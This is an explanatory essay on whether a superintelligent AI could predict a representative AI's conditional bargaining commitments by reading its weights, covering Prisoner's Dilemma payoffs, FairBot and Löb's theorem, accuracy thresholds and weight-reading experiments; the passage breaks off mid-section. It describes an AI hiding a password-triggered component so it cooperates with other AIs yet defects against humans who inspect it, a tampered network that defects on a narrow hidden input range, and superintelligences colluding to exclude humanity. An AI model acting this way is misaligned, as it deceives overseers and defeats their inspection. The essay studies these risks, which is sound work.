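# Predicting an AI's conditional commitments by reading its weights

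## The bargaining problem and the claim about reading minds

Neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, store what they have learned in weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the network, but predicting what it will do is harder. Such predictions may matter a great deal if two AIs ever have to bargain.

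Suppose one of the two is a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, with goals of its own. The other, the representative, is a network that shares human aims and bargains on humanity's behalf. The superintelligence acts as the reader. It has a copy of the representative's weights and tries to work out from them how the representative would respond to each of the reader's possible moves. Above all, it needs to know whether it can rely on a promise such as "I cooperate if you do".

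Suppose two sides each control a stock of machines and energy, and each can either disarm or strike. A war would destroy much of what they are fighting over, so both would rather divide it peacefully. But if one side disarms first, the other can strike and take everything. Nobody would be left to punish the attacker, since no court has authority over them, and reputation matters little when there is no next deal.

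### A game with no second round

Game theorists call this situation a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the game to early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a game with this structure a hundred times. Albert Tucker supplied the story of the two prisoners. The usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each cell below, the first number is the representative's payoff and the second is the superintelligence's.

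| | Superintelligence cooperates | Superintelligence defects |
|---|---|---|
| Representative cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Representative defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side gets more by defecting, whatever the other does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1, although both could have had 3 by cooperating. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as T > R > P > S, here 5 > 3 > 1 > 0, and any four numbers in that order create the same problem.

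Ordinary trust is not enough to make the players cooperate. Suppose the superintelligence assigns probability p to the representative cooperating, and nothing it does can change p. Its expected payoff is 3p from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, from defecting, so defecting is better by 1 + p. This gap grows with p, so the superintelligence gains the most from defecting when it is certain that the representative will cooperate.

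Linking the two choices would change the calculation. If the representative cooperates exactly when the superintelligence does, the superintelligence is choosing between payoffs of 3 and 1, so it does better by cooperating. A conditional commitment creates this link. It is a binding policy that makes one party's action depend on what the other does or would do. A policy is the full rule from situations to actions, including situations that never come up. Duclaux and colleagues phrase the typical case as "cooperate if and only if I can verify that you will cooperate". They study program games, in which each player submits a program that can inspect the other's before acting, and they count model weights as one possible kind of program.

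### A network small enough to read

A toy representative with six weights shows what the superintelligence would be looking at. The network takes two inputs. The first, a, is 1 if the superintelligence has bound itself to cooperate and 0 if it has not. The second, b, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how badly the superintelligence has broken past agreements. Two neurons in the middle combine the inputs, and an output neuron combines the results:

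h₁ = max(0, 2a − b)

h₂ = max(0, −a + 3b)

y = h₁ − h₂

The network cooperates if y is above zero and defects otherwise. Its weights are the multipliers 2, −1, −1 and 3 in the first two lines and 1 and −1 in the third. The max(0, …) step, which many real networks also use, turns negative numbers into zero. A forward pass means running an input through these formulas once. The values of h₁ and h₂ are called activations, and they change with the input while the weights stay the same.

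| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | y | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | cooperate |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | defect |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | defect |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −3 | defect |

Training finds the weights by correcting errors. Suppose the weight that ends up at 3, which we can call w, had started at 1.5. On the input a = 1, b = 1 the network would compute h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0.5 and y = 0.5, and so cooperate with a proven treaty-breaker. The training procedure compares this output with the desired one, calculates which way each weight would have to move to shrink the error, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. On this input the output is 2 − w, so raising w lowers the output, and once w passes 2 the network defects. (Real training moves all the weights together, over many examples.) No programmer writes down the rule about treaty-breakers, because it exists only as the joint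 effect of six numbers.

With so few numbers, anyone can recover the rule by algebra. If a = 0, then y = −3b, which is never above zero, so the network always defects. If a = 1, then y is positive for small b, falls as 3 − 4b once b exceeds one third, and reaches zero at b = 0.75. The network therefore cooperates if the other side has bound itself and its record of breaches is below 0.75, and otherwise defects. Working this out is an example of weight reading, which means inferring from a network's weights what it would do on an input without running it on that input. The rule covers every value of b, including those that never appeared in training.

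Interpretability is the study of how a network's weights and activations produce its behaviour. Researchers in the field attempt something similar for real networks, where the middle neurons have no labels and the weights can number in the trillions. In a 2022 list of dangers on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky called the contents of these networks "giant inscrutable matrices". He wrote that pictures of a network's attention do not help us tell whether it was planning to kill us.

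### Who can read whom

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, draw a conclusion about bargaining from this opacity. Their essay *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, starts with a young AI that humans could still shut down. The humans offer to let it grow into a superintelligence in return for a share of the universe's resources. Even if the AI can bind itself to the deal, the humans cannot distinguish an AI that has done so from one that is lying, or from one that is wrong about how it will reason once it is far more capable. They also cannot punish it after it has grown.

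Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. The price is $8,000, and only the salesman knows whether the car works. To come out ahead on average, the buyer needs a better than 80% chance that it does. Estimating the odds isn't enough, because the salesmen in the example are smarter than the buyer and offer the broken cars to people they can tell are unable to check. Yudkowsky and Soares think a realistic AI would resemble a salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else, so the buyer can only do better by learning to tell working cars from broken ones.

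Soares makes the same point in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Someone takes a rough look at an AI's code, guesses a 50% chance that it will hand over half the universe, and releases it for an expected quarter of the universe. They would also release an AI that intends to keep everything, because it looks the same from outside, and that AI would end up with twice as much. So the AI gains nothing by keeping the promise. It would gain something only if the human's decision depended on what the AI would actually do later.

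On this view, two superintelligences are in a better position because each could read and understand the other's mind. The formal support comes from toy programs such as MIRI's FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. Yudkowsky concludes in his list that if twenty superintelligences and humanity shared a world, the natural outcome would be for the twenty to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

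Researchers have proved part of this claim, that checkable commitments can sustain cooperation, at least for toy programs. The other part, that superintelligences could check each other's commitments, is a forecast about abilities nobody has observed. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's list, doubts that an AI's values will take the form of an explicit formula that others can inspect, and points out that an AI might deceive the others about which code it is running. It still predicts that AIs will cooperate more with each other than with humans.

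### Sending a network to the table

Yudkowsky's stated reason for excluding humans is that "humans can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligences", but humans could send an AI to do this reasoning as their representative. Unlike a human brain, the AI's weights can be given to the superintelligence, which can then check whether "I cooperate if you do" describes what the AI would in fact do.

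This reply assumes a lot, because the representative has to share human aims. Against a similar proposal, Soares argues that anyone able to verify that an alien AI will keep a beneficial bargain could more easily build an AI that does the beneficial thing unconditionally. That seems right about the representative, because its builders must already have solved alignment. But a bargain can still be worth having, because the superintelligence exists anyway and has its own resources. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* considers instead sending a great many AIs that each approximate human values with random errors. Unlike the errors of a single representative, theirs would cancel out if they were uncorrelated and the AIs had equal bargaining power. The paper calls the first condition wildly optimistic and the second somewhat optimistic.

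It does have a reason to be legible, meaning built so that another party can correctly verify the relevant behaviour. A commenter in the forum discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code* compares this to airport security. A clever passenger might smuggle something past the guards, but the guards don't have to be cleverer than the passenger. They only have to make smuggling more trouble than it is worth. Another participant doubts that complex models can be understood without simulating them in full, which would take a large advantage in computing power. That would be a serious obstacle between equals, but here the superintelligence may well have the advantage, and it already has the weights, so it can run its copy. However, each run shows the AI's behaviour on only one input, not its policy across all inputs.

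Joey Marcellino raises a more basic objection in a short post on the forum LessWrong. Much has been written about superintelligences proving things about each other's source code, but that "source code" is likely to be a neural network, which formal methods do not suit, so it is not at all clear that the computation is feasible. FairBot searches for a proof about a short program, not about a trillion trained numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this. They use proof as a stand-in for reasoning in general and do not expect real AIs to run on it. They add that no known theorem about an AI can both be proved in an unknown environment and guarantee that the AI will turn out well for everyone.

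So Marcellino's objection weakens the formal model more than it weakens the bargain. The bargain requires a reader that can reliably predict the representative's answers, by any mix of analysis and experiment, but it does not require a proof. The objection still casts doubt on whether any such mix is feasible at full scale.

One reply to Marcellino was that superintelligences deep into an intelligence explosion, a period in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, may no longer be neural networks of this kind. Several proposals describe how that could happen. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that interpretability methods can extract what networks have learned and turn it into formal representations that mathematicians and machines can reason about. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark conjectures that as a network becomes more intelligent, a larger share of its knowledge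 can be extracted, so systems near superintelligence could export what they know into provably safe code. *Proof of Collusion* suggests that formal verification of neural networks, together with cryptography, might let future AIs cooperate very widely, which its author thinks could be very bad.

The counterargument is reasonable for superintelligences, but the network being inspected in this bargain is the representative. If humans build the representative with something like present methods, it will be a neural network regardless of what form the superintelligence takes. Tegmark's conjecture also concerns knowledge, such as a procedure for sorting a list. How a system would respond to a threat or a partly kept promise may be much harder to export from a neural network.

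### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a deal between a superintelligence and a readable representative comes down to this:

1. With no punishment afterwards, a deal needs a conditional commitment.
2. The commitment affects the reader's choice only if the reader can predict it.
3. The representative's weights fix its behaviour: the same weights and the same input give the same output.
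4. A strong enough reader can extract that behaviour from the weights.
5. So the deal is possible.

Premise 2 does not specify how accurate the prediction has to be, which depends on the payoffs. Premise 3 holds almost by definition for the toy network, but it needs qualifying for deployed systems. Many of them choose their outputs partly at random or consult a memory outside the weights. The agent reading the weights must also know that its copy matches the network that will act.

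Most of the difficulties concern premise 4. Because of superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has neurons, a single neuron need not represent anything as simple as a or b. In a large network, the algebra may grow from a few lines to more than any reader could compute. The weights determine what the representative would do in a bargain unlike anything in its training, but a reader's simplified account of them may hold only for familiar cases. The main hope for premise 4 is the gap in capability between the two sides, but it is an open question whether being far more capable than a network makes that network easy to read.

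Another difficulty is that the conclusion may not follow even if all four premises are true. The premises let the superintelligence predict the representative, but they give the representative no way to predict the superintelligence. A promise to cooperate "if you do" requires the representative to know whether the superintelligence will cooperate.

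## What a conditional commitment is and how accurately it must be predicted

When both sides make their cooperation conditional, each choice depends on the other. Game theorists have found programs that resolve this circularity, at least when each can read the other's code exactly. A reader of neural networks will have less information to work with, so it also matters how often its predictions must be right.

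### Promises, intentions, goals and threats

A conditional commitment is a policy, so it also covers moves the other side never makes. The six-weight network defects against a superintelligence that has not bound itself. That part of its policy matters even if the superintelligence always binds itself, because it does so to avoid the defection.

A network can output the promise "I cooperate if you do" whatever its weights would make it do later. A present intention is slightly more informative, because it is a plan formed for the current input, and the activations may contain signs of it. But the plan can change with the next message, and it does not reveal what the network would plan in another situation. Knowing a network's goals narrows down its behavior even less. Two networks with the goal of protecting human interests might respond differently to a broken treaty, one with war and the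 other with a new offer.

An unconditional threat, such as "I will strike unless you hand over 70%, whatever you have committed to", does fix behaviour. The other side can still avoid the strike by handing over the 70%, but its own commitments will not change the demand. If both sides make such threats, they may end up fighting even though each can read the other perfectly.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) treats a conditional commitment as a program in a program game. Each program must return an answer against every program it might be paired with, so no two programs can wait for each other forever.

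### Programs that recognise a partner

The simplest program that cooperates safely is CliqueBot. It compares the other program's source code with its own and cooperates only if the two match character for character. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz gave the name "program equilibrium" to a pair of programs where neither player would do better by changing only their own program.

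CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't affect how the program behaves, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. A superintelligence and a representative built by humans would presumably not share their code, so they would have to judge each other by behaviour.

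*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will. FairBot searches for this proof in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

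FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste. Before cooperating, their PrudentBot must also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it defects against the unconditional cooperator and gets 5. So a representative that always cooperated would be very easy to read but would still get 0 against a superintelligence that played like PrudentBot.

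### Why two FairBots cooperate

When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other cooperates. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with the code. A theorem in mathematical logic that Martin Löb published in 1955 determines which one occurs.

Let φ stand for "both FairBots cooperate" and □φ for "there is a proof of φ". If there is a proof of φ, both FairBots will find it and cooperate. This argument shows that □φ → φ, and it is simple enough to carry out inside Peano Arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, whenever Peano Arithmetic proves □φ → φ, it also proves φ. So there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate, and both find it and cooperate.

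Anyone who trusts the axioms believes that provable statements are true, but the axioms prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only for statements φ that they also prove. To see why, let L be the self-referential statement "if L has a proof, then both FairBots cooperate".

1. Suppose L has a proof. A machine can check proofs, so there is also a proof that L has a proof.
2. Combine the two. One proof establishes "if L has a proof, then both cooperate", and the other establishes that L has a proof. Together they make a proof that both cooperate.
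3. If there is a proof that both cooperate, the FairBots find it and do cooperate. This follows from their code.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if L has a proof, both FairBots cooperate. That is exactly what L asserts, so we have just proved L.
5. L therefore has a proof, and by step 4 both FairBots cooperate.

Peano Arithmetic is strong enough for every step, so the proof is there for the FairBots to find.

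The same argument can also lead to mutual defection. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) defines CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. If there is a proof that two CupodBots defect against each other, both will find it and defect. Replacing "cooperate" with "defect" in the five steps shows that such a proof exists. So two CupodBots with enough room to search defect, while two FairBots cooperate, even though CupodBot's policy sounds friendlier.

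### Proofs of limited length

FairBot might search forever for a proof that its opponent cooperates. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is a version that can run, because it only checks proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. Critch and colleagues show that the limit can change the outcome, using CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which has the same kind of limit, against a program that always defects. With a limit of ten characters, CupodBot finds no proof and cooperates, so the defector exploits it. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

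A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length shows that two DupocBots cooperate if their shared limit is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues have verified this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their argument shows that a sufficient limit exists but doesn't calculate it. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists the missing calculation as an open problem: given a proof of □φ → φ with a certain number of symbols, how many symbols does the shortest proof of φ need?

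All these results assume that each program receives the other's true and complete source code, that the proof system is sound (it proves only true statements), and that the search limit is high enough to allow the required proof.

Even with perfect access to its opponent's code, a program can fail to recognise that the opponent will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues construct CupodTrollBot, a program that defects only if it proves that its opponent is CupodBot. Against DupocBot, it finds no such proof, so it cooperates. To establish this, DupocBot must prove that a search as long as its own finds nothing. Whether that proof is short enough for DupocBot to find depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If it is too long, DupocBot defects even though CupodTrollBot cooperates.

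Levine describes programs that, instead of proving what the other program will do, run its code and respond to the result. Two such programs would simulate each other endlessly, so each has a small chance of acting without simulating. If that chance is 5%, the chain of nested simulations stops after 20 levels on average. Supporters of this approach consider it more robust than the one based on Löb's theorem. It still requires an exact copy of the other program and enough compute to run it many times.

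A reader who has no proof and too little computing power for a full simulation can still have some confidence in a prediction. Levine suggests logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each statement as a share on a stock market, with the probability as its price, and sets prices so that no trader with limited computing power and limited risk can make unlimited profits. One statement could be "the representative cooperates", and its price would change as the reader works out more of the code's consequences.

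### Depending on what the other would really do

For anyone to have a reason to cooperate, one side's choice must depend on what the other would actually do. Confidence alone is not enough, as Soares's example of the AI released on a guess illustrates.

Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, shows the difference. A predictor puts $1 million in a box only if it predicts that you won't take a second box containing $1,000. If the predictor is at all accurate, you do better by taking only the first box. If it instead decides whether to fill the first box without predicting anything, you should take both, because your choice no longer affects whether the million is there.

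Soares puts the accuracy the predictor needs at just over 50.05%, because the $1,000 is so small compared with the $1 million. But the prediction must depend at least somewhat on the agent's choice.

Soares describes how an AI could take advantage of humans who can't fully read its mind. It hides a small component in a part of its mind that humans find hard to follow. The component makes it cooperate only with those who read it closely enough to find its password, "potato". An alien superintelligence examines the AI, finds the component, says "potato" and gets cooperation. The humans understand most of what they see, conclude that the AI is basically a conditional cooperator, and release it. It then defects against them because they never found the password.

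In the bargain considered here, the representative is the party more likely to miss a password. The superintelligence could keep every agreement with other superintelligences and still break the one with the representative, so a good record with them would be weak evidence that it would keep this one. Even Soares is unsure how much a superintelligence would gain from concealment, since hidden components might deter partners who would otherwise have cooperated.

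Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result. A player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player prefers. If both players can do this and neither chooses its program at random, reading each other's programs adds no stable outcomes to those of the original game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the only stable outcome is then mutual defection.

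In black-box testing, the reader sees only a network's answers to a set of test inputs, and the network could behave differently on all the others. Having the weights helps, because two networks of the same design that behave differently must have different weights. But a reader who cannot tell which differences in the weights matter is hardly better off than one who has only the test results.

### How often the prediction has to be right

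Suppose the reader cooperates exactly when it predicts that the representative will cooperate, and its prediction is right with probability p whatever the representative does. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector.

If the representative cooperates, the reader foresees this with probability p and both get R. Otherwise the reader defects and the representative gets S. If the representative defects, the reader foresees that with probability p and both get P. Otherwise the reader cooperates and the representative gets T. The representative's expected payoffs are:

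Cooperating: pR + (1 − p)S

Defecting: pP + (1 − p)T

Cooperating is better if p(R − P) > (1 − p)(T − S), or equivalently if

p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the required accuracy is 5/(5 + 2) = 5/7, or about 71%. If the reader is right 60% of the time, the representative expects 1.8 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting. At 80%, it expects 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting.

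R − P is what a side gains from peace rather than war. T − S is the gap between exploiting the other side and being exploited, so it measures how much a wrong prediction matters. In a Prisoner's Dilemma T − S is always larger than R − P, and the threshold is therefore always above one half. How far above depends on the payoffs:

| T, R, P, S | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 5, 4.5, 0.5, 0 | 5/9, about 56% |
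| 3, 2, 0, −1 | 2/3, about 67% |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 5/7, about 71% |
| 100, 3, 1, 0 | 100/102, about 98% |

In the last row, a successful surprise attack is worth far more than peace. If the same is true of a war between superintelligent powers, predicting commitments correctly nine times out of ten is not accurate enough.

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) derives a closely related condition to explain why people cooperate in one-shot experiments. It proposes that people expect others to notice when they are about to defect, as poker players notice tells. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b. The player believes that the other will cooperate with probability β, and will notice a planned defection and defect in return with probability α. Cooperating is then rational if and only if αβb ≥ c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1, and αβ must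 be at least 1/3. A reader that is right two thirds of the time corresponds to β = 2/3 and α = 1/2, which makes αβ exactly 1/3.

So far we have assumed that the superintelligence cooperates when it predicts that the representative will cooperate. But it has a reason to do this only if the representative's choice depends on what the superintelligence chooses.

The same calculation applies to the superintelligence, with the roles swapped. Suppose the representative cooperates exactly when it predicts that the superintelligence will, and is right with probability q. The superintelligence then expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting, so it gains by cooperating only if q is also above 5/7. The superintelligence's skill at reading can raise p but not q, which becomes a serious problem when only one side can read the other.

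A single accuracy figure can also mislead, because the reader can make two kinds of mistake. Let a be the probability that the reader predicts cooperation when the representative would cooperate, and f the probability that it predicts cooperation when the representative would defect. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the representative does better by cooperating if 3a > 1 + 4f. A reader that never mistakes a defector for a cooperator therefore only needs to recognise slightly more than a third of cooperators. If it recognises every cooperator, it must mistake fewer than half of defectors for cooperators.

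A reader that always predicts cooperation has a = 1 and f = 1, so it fails the test, even though it would score 95% on a collection of networks of which 95% cooperate. As in Soares's point about sensitivity, this high score doesn't mean that any network in the collection has a reason to cooperate.

Language models can already exceed 5/7 accuracy (about 71%) on an easier version of the task. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the source code of 239 human-written programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% accuracy after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% after they scrambled every name in the code.

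These figures are encouraging, but the test used one fixed opponent and human-written Python code. It provides little evidence about trained weights, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe as opaque by comparison. Overall accuracy also doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake. The models did worse on programs that act partly at random, as many deployed AI systems do.

### Knowing only part of the program

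The partial-transparency model of Duclaux and colleagues covers cases between perfect access to an opponent's code and none. Each program receives a belief instead of its opponent's code. The belief is a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. A version of DupocBot adds up the probabilities of all the programs that it can prove would cooperate with it if they could identify it with certainty. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold α, called its caution. With α = 0.8, it must assign at least 80% probability to facing one of these programs.

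This version lacks the guarantee that made DupocBot safe. Its proofs about the programs on the list are still correct, but the real opponent might not be on the list.

Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments with eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector, and with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They measured transparency, t, as the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program's information removes, from 0 (no information) to 1 (exact identification). They raised t in steps of 0.01 to find where full cooperation first became an equilibrium.

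They did this with two kinds of information. Behavioural information makes it hard to distinguish programs that act alike against the other members of the group, and syntactic information does the same for programs whose code has a similar structure.

| Caution α | Transparency needed, behavioural | Transparency needed, syntactic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
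| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural information and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection, but at t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears. In simulations where programs with higher payoffs become more common, every population ended up cooperating fully at t = 0.48 and above.

With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is three bits. At t = 0.48, about 1.56 bits remain on average, roughly the uncertainty left by three equally likely candidates. So moderately cautious programs can cooperate without identifying each other. Programs that require certainty need full transparency, and a superintelligence with the same requirement would need to read the representative perfectly.

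These values of t measure knowledge of which program the opponent is, and only indirectly knowledge of what it will do, so they are not the same as the accuracy p. They also depend on the choice of eight programs and on an assumption about the unsolved question of proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, disappear as transparency increases, and then return.

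Mutual defection also remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, including t = 1, because if one side always defects, the other can do no better than to defect as well.

### Dividing a resource

A Prisoner's Dilemma has only one cooperative outcome, whereas a real bargain may have many, and each side will prefer a different one. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes how two AIs might make commitments about shares of a contested resource. Before bargaining, each can bind itself to a program or to limits on which program it will use. It can also open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare in other ways, such as thinking longer. Bargaining begins once both know which program each has chosen. The AIs then either agree on compatible demands or fall back on their outside options, such as leaving the resource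 alone or fighting over it.

Suppose the representative has bound itself to accept no less than 50 units out of 100, and the superintelligence no less than 70, the same demands as in one of DiGiovanni's examples. The demands add up to 120, so the two sides fight. If the war destroys 60 units and they split the rest evenly, each ends up with 20. The representative would have been better off accepting the 30 units left over from the superintelligence's demand, and the superintelligence would have been better off accepting an even split of the original 100.

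Neither commitment was foolish. A representative that accepted anything above 20 would invite a demand for nearly 80, so it had a reason to set a higher minimum. The superintelligence might have expected the representative to give way. Each learns the other's program only after both are bound, so even perfect prediction comes too late to help.

The commitments can be more flexible than fixed demands. DiGiovanni gives the example of a program that demands everything if it can prove the other side would eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if the two sides disagree. This program would take all 100 units from an opponent that always yields, but it would still fight the superintelligence that insists on 70.

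An AI might also refuse to look at the other's commitments for a while. The superintelligence has an incentive to demand 70 early if it expects the demand to sway the representative. The representative can remove that incentive by making sure it won't learn of an early demand. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because the other side might do the same.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that conditional programs can fail in this way even when the players can read each other's code. In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 gives the principals payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each principal thinks the other has probably submitted a program that gives way to any program that always chooses its own principal's favourite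 slot. So each submits a program that always chooses their own favourite, and the meeting never happens.

The proposed remedy is renegotiation, in which each program first works out what would happen by default. If the result is wasteful and both programs accept the same improvement, they switch to it. Here they could agree to replace any clash with slot 3, which gives both principals 1 instead of 0. Under fairly mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that can renegotiate.

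However, the guarantee secures each player only the lowest payoff that player would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. This minimum is 1 in the meeting example. It can be nothing when two sides divide a single resource, because even giving everything to one side is efficient.

DiGiovanni's bargaining model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. If the sides do have private information, war can also start because a side that is stronger than it looks may reject an offer that seems generous to the other. In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) let agents commit to revealing their private information only under certain conditions. They identify cases in which this achieves full cooperation but revealing everything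 unconditionally does not. The representative may be unable to withhold anything stored in its weights, because the superintelligence already has a copy of them.

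## Reading weights: what it means and what AI systems can read today

A superintelligence with a copy of the representative's weights can run the copy, look inside it while it runs, compute summary numbers from the weights, or work out the rule they implement. Researchers have called several of these "reading" a network, but only working out the rule reveals how the representative would respond to a move that nobody has thought to try.

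### Four things to do with a network

The toy representative with six weights computes h₁ = max(0, 2a − b) and h₂ = max(0, −a + 3b), and cooperates if h₁ − h₂ is above zero. Once the superintelligence has bound itself (a = 1), the representative cooperates whenever the superintelligence's record of breaches, b, is below 0.75.

Now suppose someone has tampered with the network by adding three neurons:

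s = 1000·max(0, b − 0.42) − 2000·max(0, b − 0.43) + 1000·max(0, b − 0.44)

y = h₁ − h₂ − s

The new quantity s is zero except between b = 0.42 and b = 0.44, where it rises to 10 and falls back to zero. A superintelligence that has bound itself and has a record of 0.43 would expect cooperation but get defection.

Running the network means giving it an input and observing its output. A tester who sets a = 1 and tries b = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gets the same eleven answers that the original network gives, because none of these values of b lies between 0.42 and 0.44.

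Inspecting means looking at the activations during a run. At b = 0.5 the new neurons contribute 80, −140 and 60 to s, which cancel out. An inspector would notice something odd but wouldn't learn what it is for. At b = 0.4 all three neurons are at zero, so there would be nothing to notice. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler parts, are tools for inspection.

Measuring means computing statistics of the weights, such as their average or largest value, without giving the network any input. The largest weight here has jumped from 3 to 2,000, which is a reason for suspicion, but we can't tell from that what the network does. Statistics can also stay the same when the network's behavior reverses. If we swap the original network's two output weights, so that y = h₂ − h₁, its average and largest weights don't change, but it now defects against a superintelligence that has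 bound itself and kept every agreement, and cooperates with one that has bound itself and broken them all.

Measuring weights can still be useful. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that treats weights as data. In 2020, Unterthiner and colleagues used only weight statistics to predict the accuracy of small trained networks, and their predictions accounted for at least 98% of the variation in accuracy.

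Reading a network's weights means recovering the rule it follows. In the tampered network, the slope of s can change only at the constants 0.42, 0.43 and 0.44, so the reader doesn't have to guess that 0.43 is worth trying. A little algebra shows that, with a = 1, the network defects when b is between about 0.421 and 0.439, and again from 0.75 upwards.

A reader can also work out what the network does for some inputs without recovering the whole rule. In the original network, if a = 1 and b is between 0 and 0.5, then h₁ is at least 1.5 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so y is at least 1 and the network cooperates. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs, which no number of test runs could do.

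### Doing the sums by hand

Anyone who has the weights can also pick an input and compute h₁, h₂ and y on paper. This gives the same result as executing the network on a computer, one answer for one input, so simulating a forward pass by hand counts as running the network. This is easy to overlook when a language model receives the weights as text and does the arithmetic in its reasoning.

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a reader, the small open language model Qwen 2.5 3B, to do this arithmetic. Its targets were toy transformers, small versions of the kind of network behind today's language models. Each had about 2,000 weights and sorted sequences of four tokens into ten classes. The reader received each row of weights as if it were a word, with a label for the matrix it came from. It trained on a different target at every step, so it could not memorise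 any of them.

The reader first had to learn to multiply a row of weights by a list of numbers and add up the products. Its accuracy stayed at about 10%, chance level, for some 2,000 training steps and then jumped to about 92%. But when it had to compute a whole block of a network at once, its accuracy plateaued at 45%.

The block adds its result to its own input, and a classifier that sees only this input, without the block's weights, already scores 45.1%. The reader had learned this shortcut and never learned to process the weight matrices. Kabra and colleagues then split the computation into five passes of the reader, one for each multiplication by a weight matrix, and used ordinary code for the steps in between. Accuracy on networks the reader had never seen rose to 99.0%. They conclude that the reader already had the information but could not chain the operations together.

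Here the reader succeeded in running a network from its weights. A superintelligence gains little from this, since it can already run its copy of the representative. The 45% plateau may be more useful, because it shows that a reader can score far above chance without using the weights it is supposed to read.

### Policies for a repeated game

The experiment closest to the bargain uses networks that play a repeated game. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) built networks with 1,218 weights that choose between two actions in every round. Each network's only inputs are the opponent's previous action and whether this is the first round. Any other information it uses from earlier rounds has to be stored in its 32 hidden neurons, whose values carry over from round to round.

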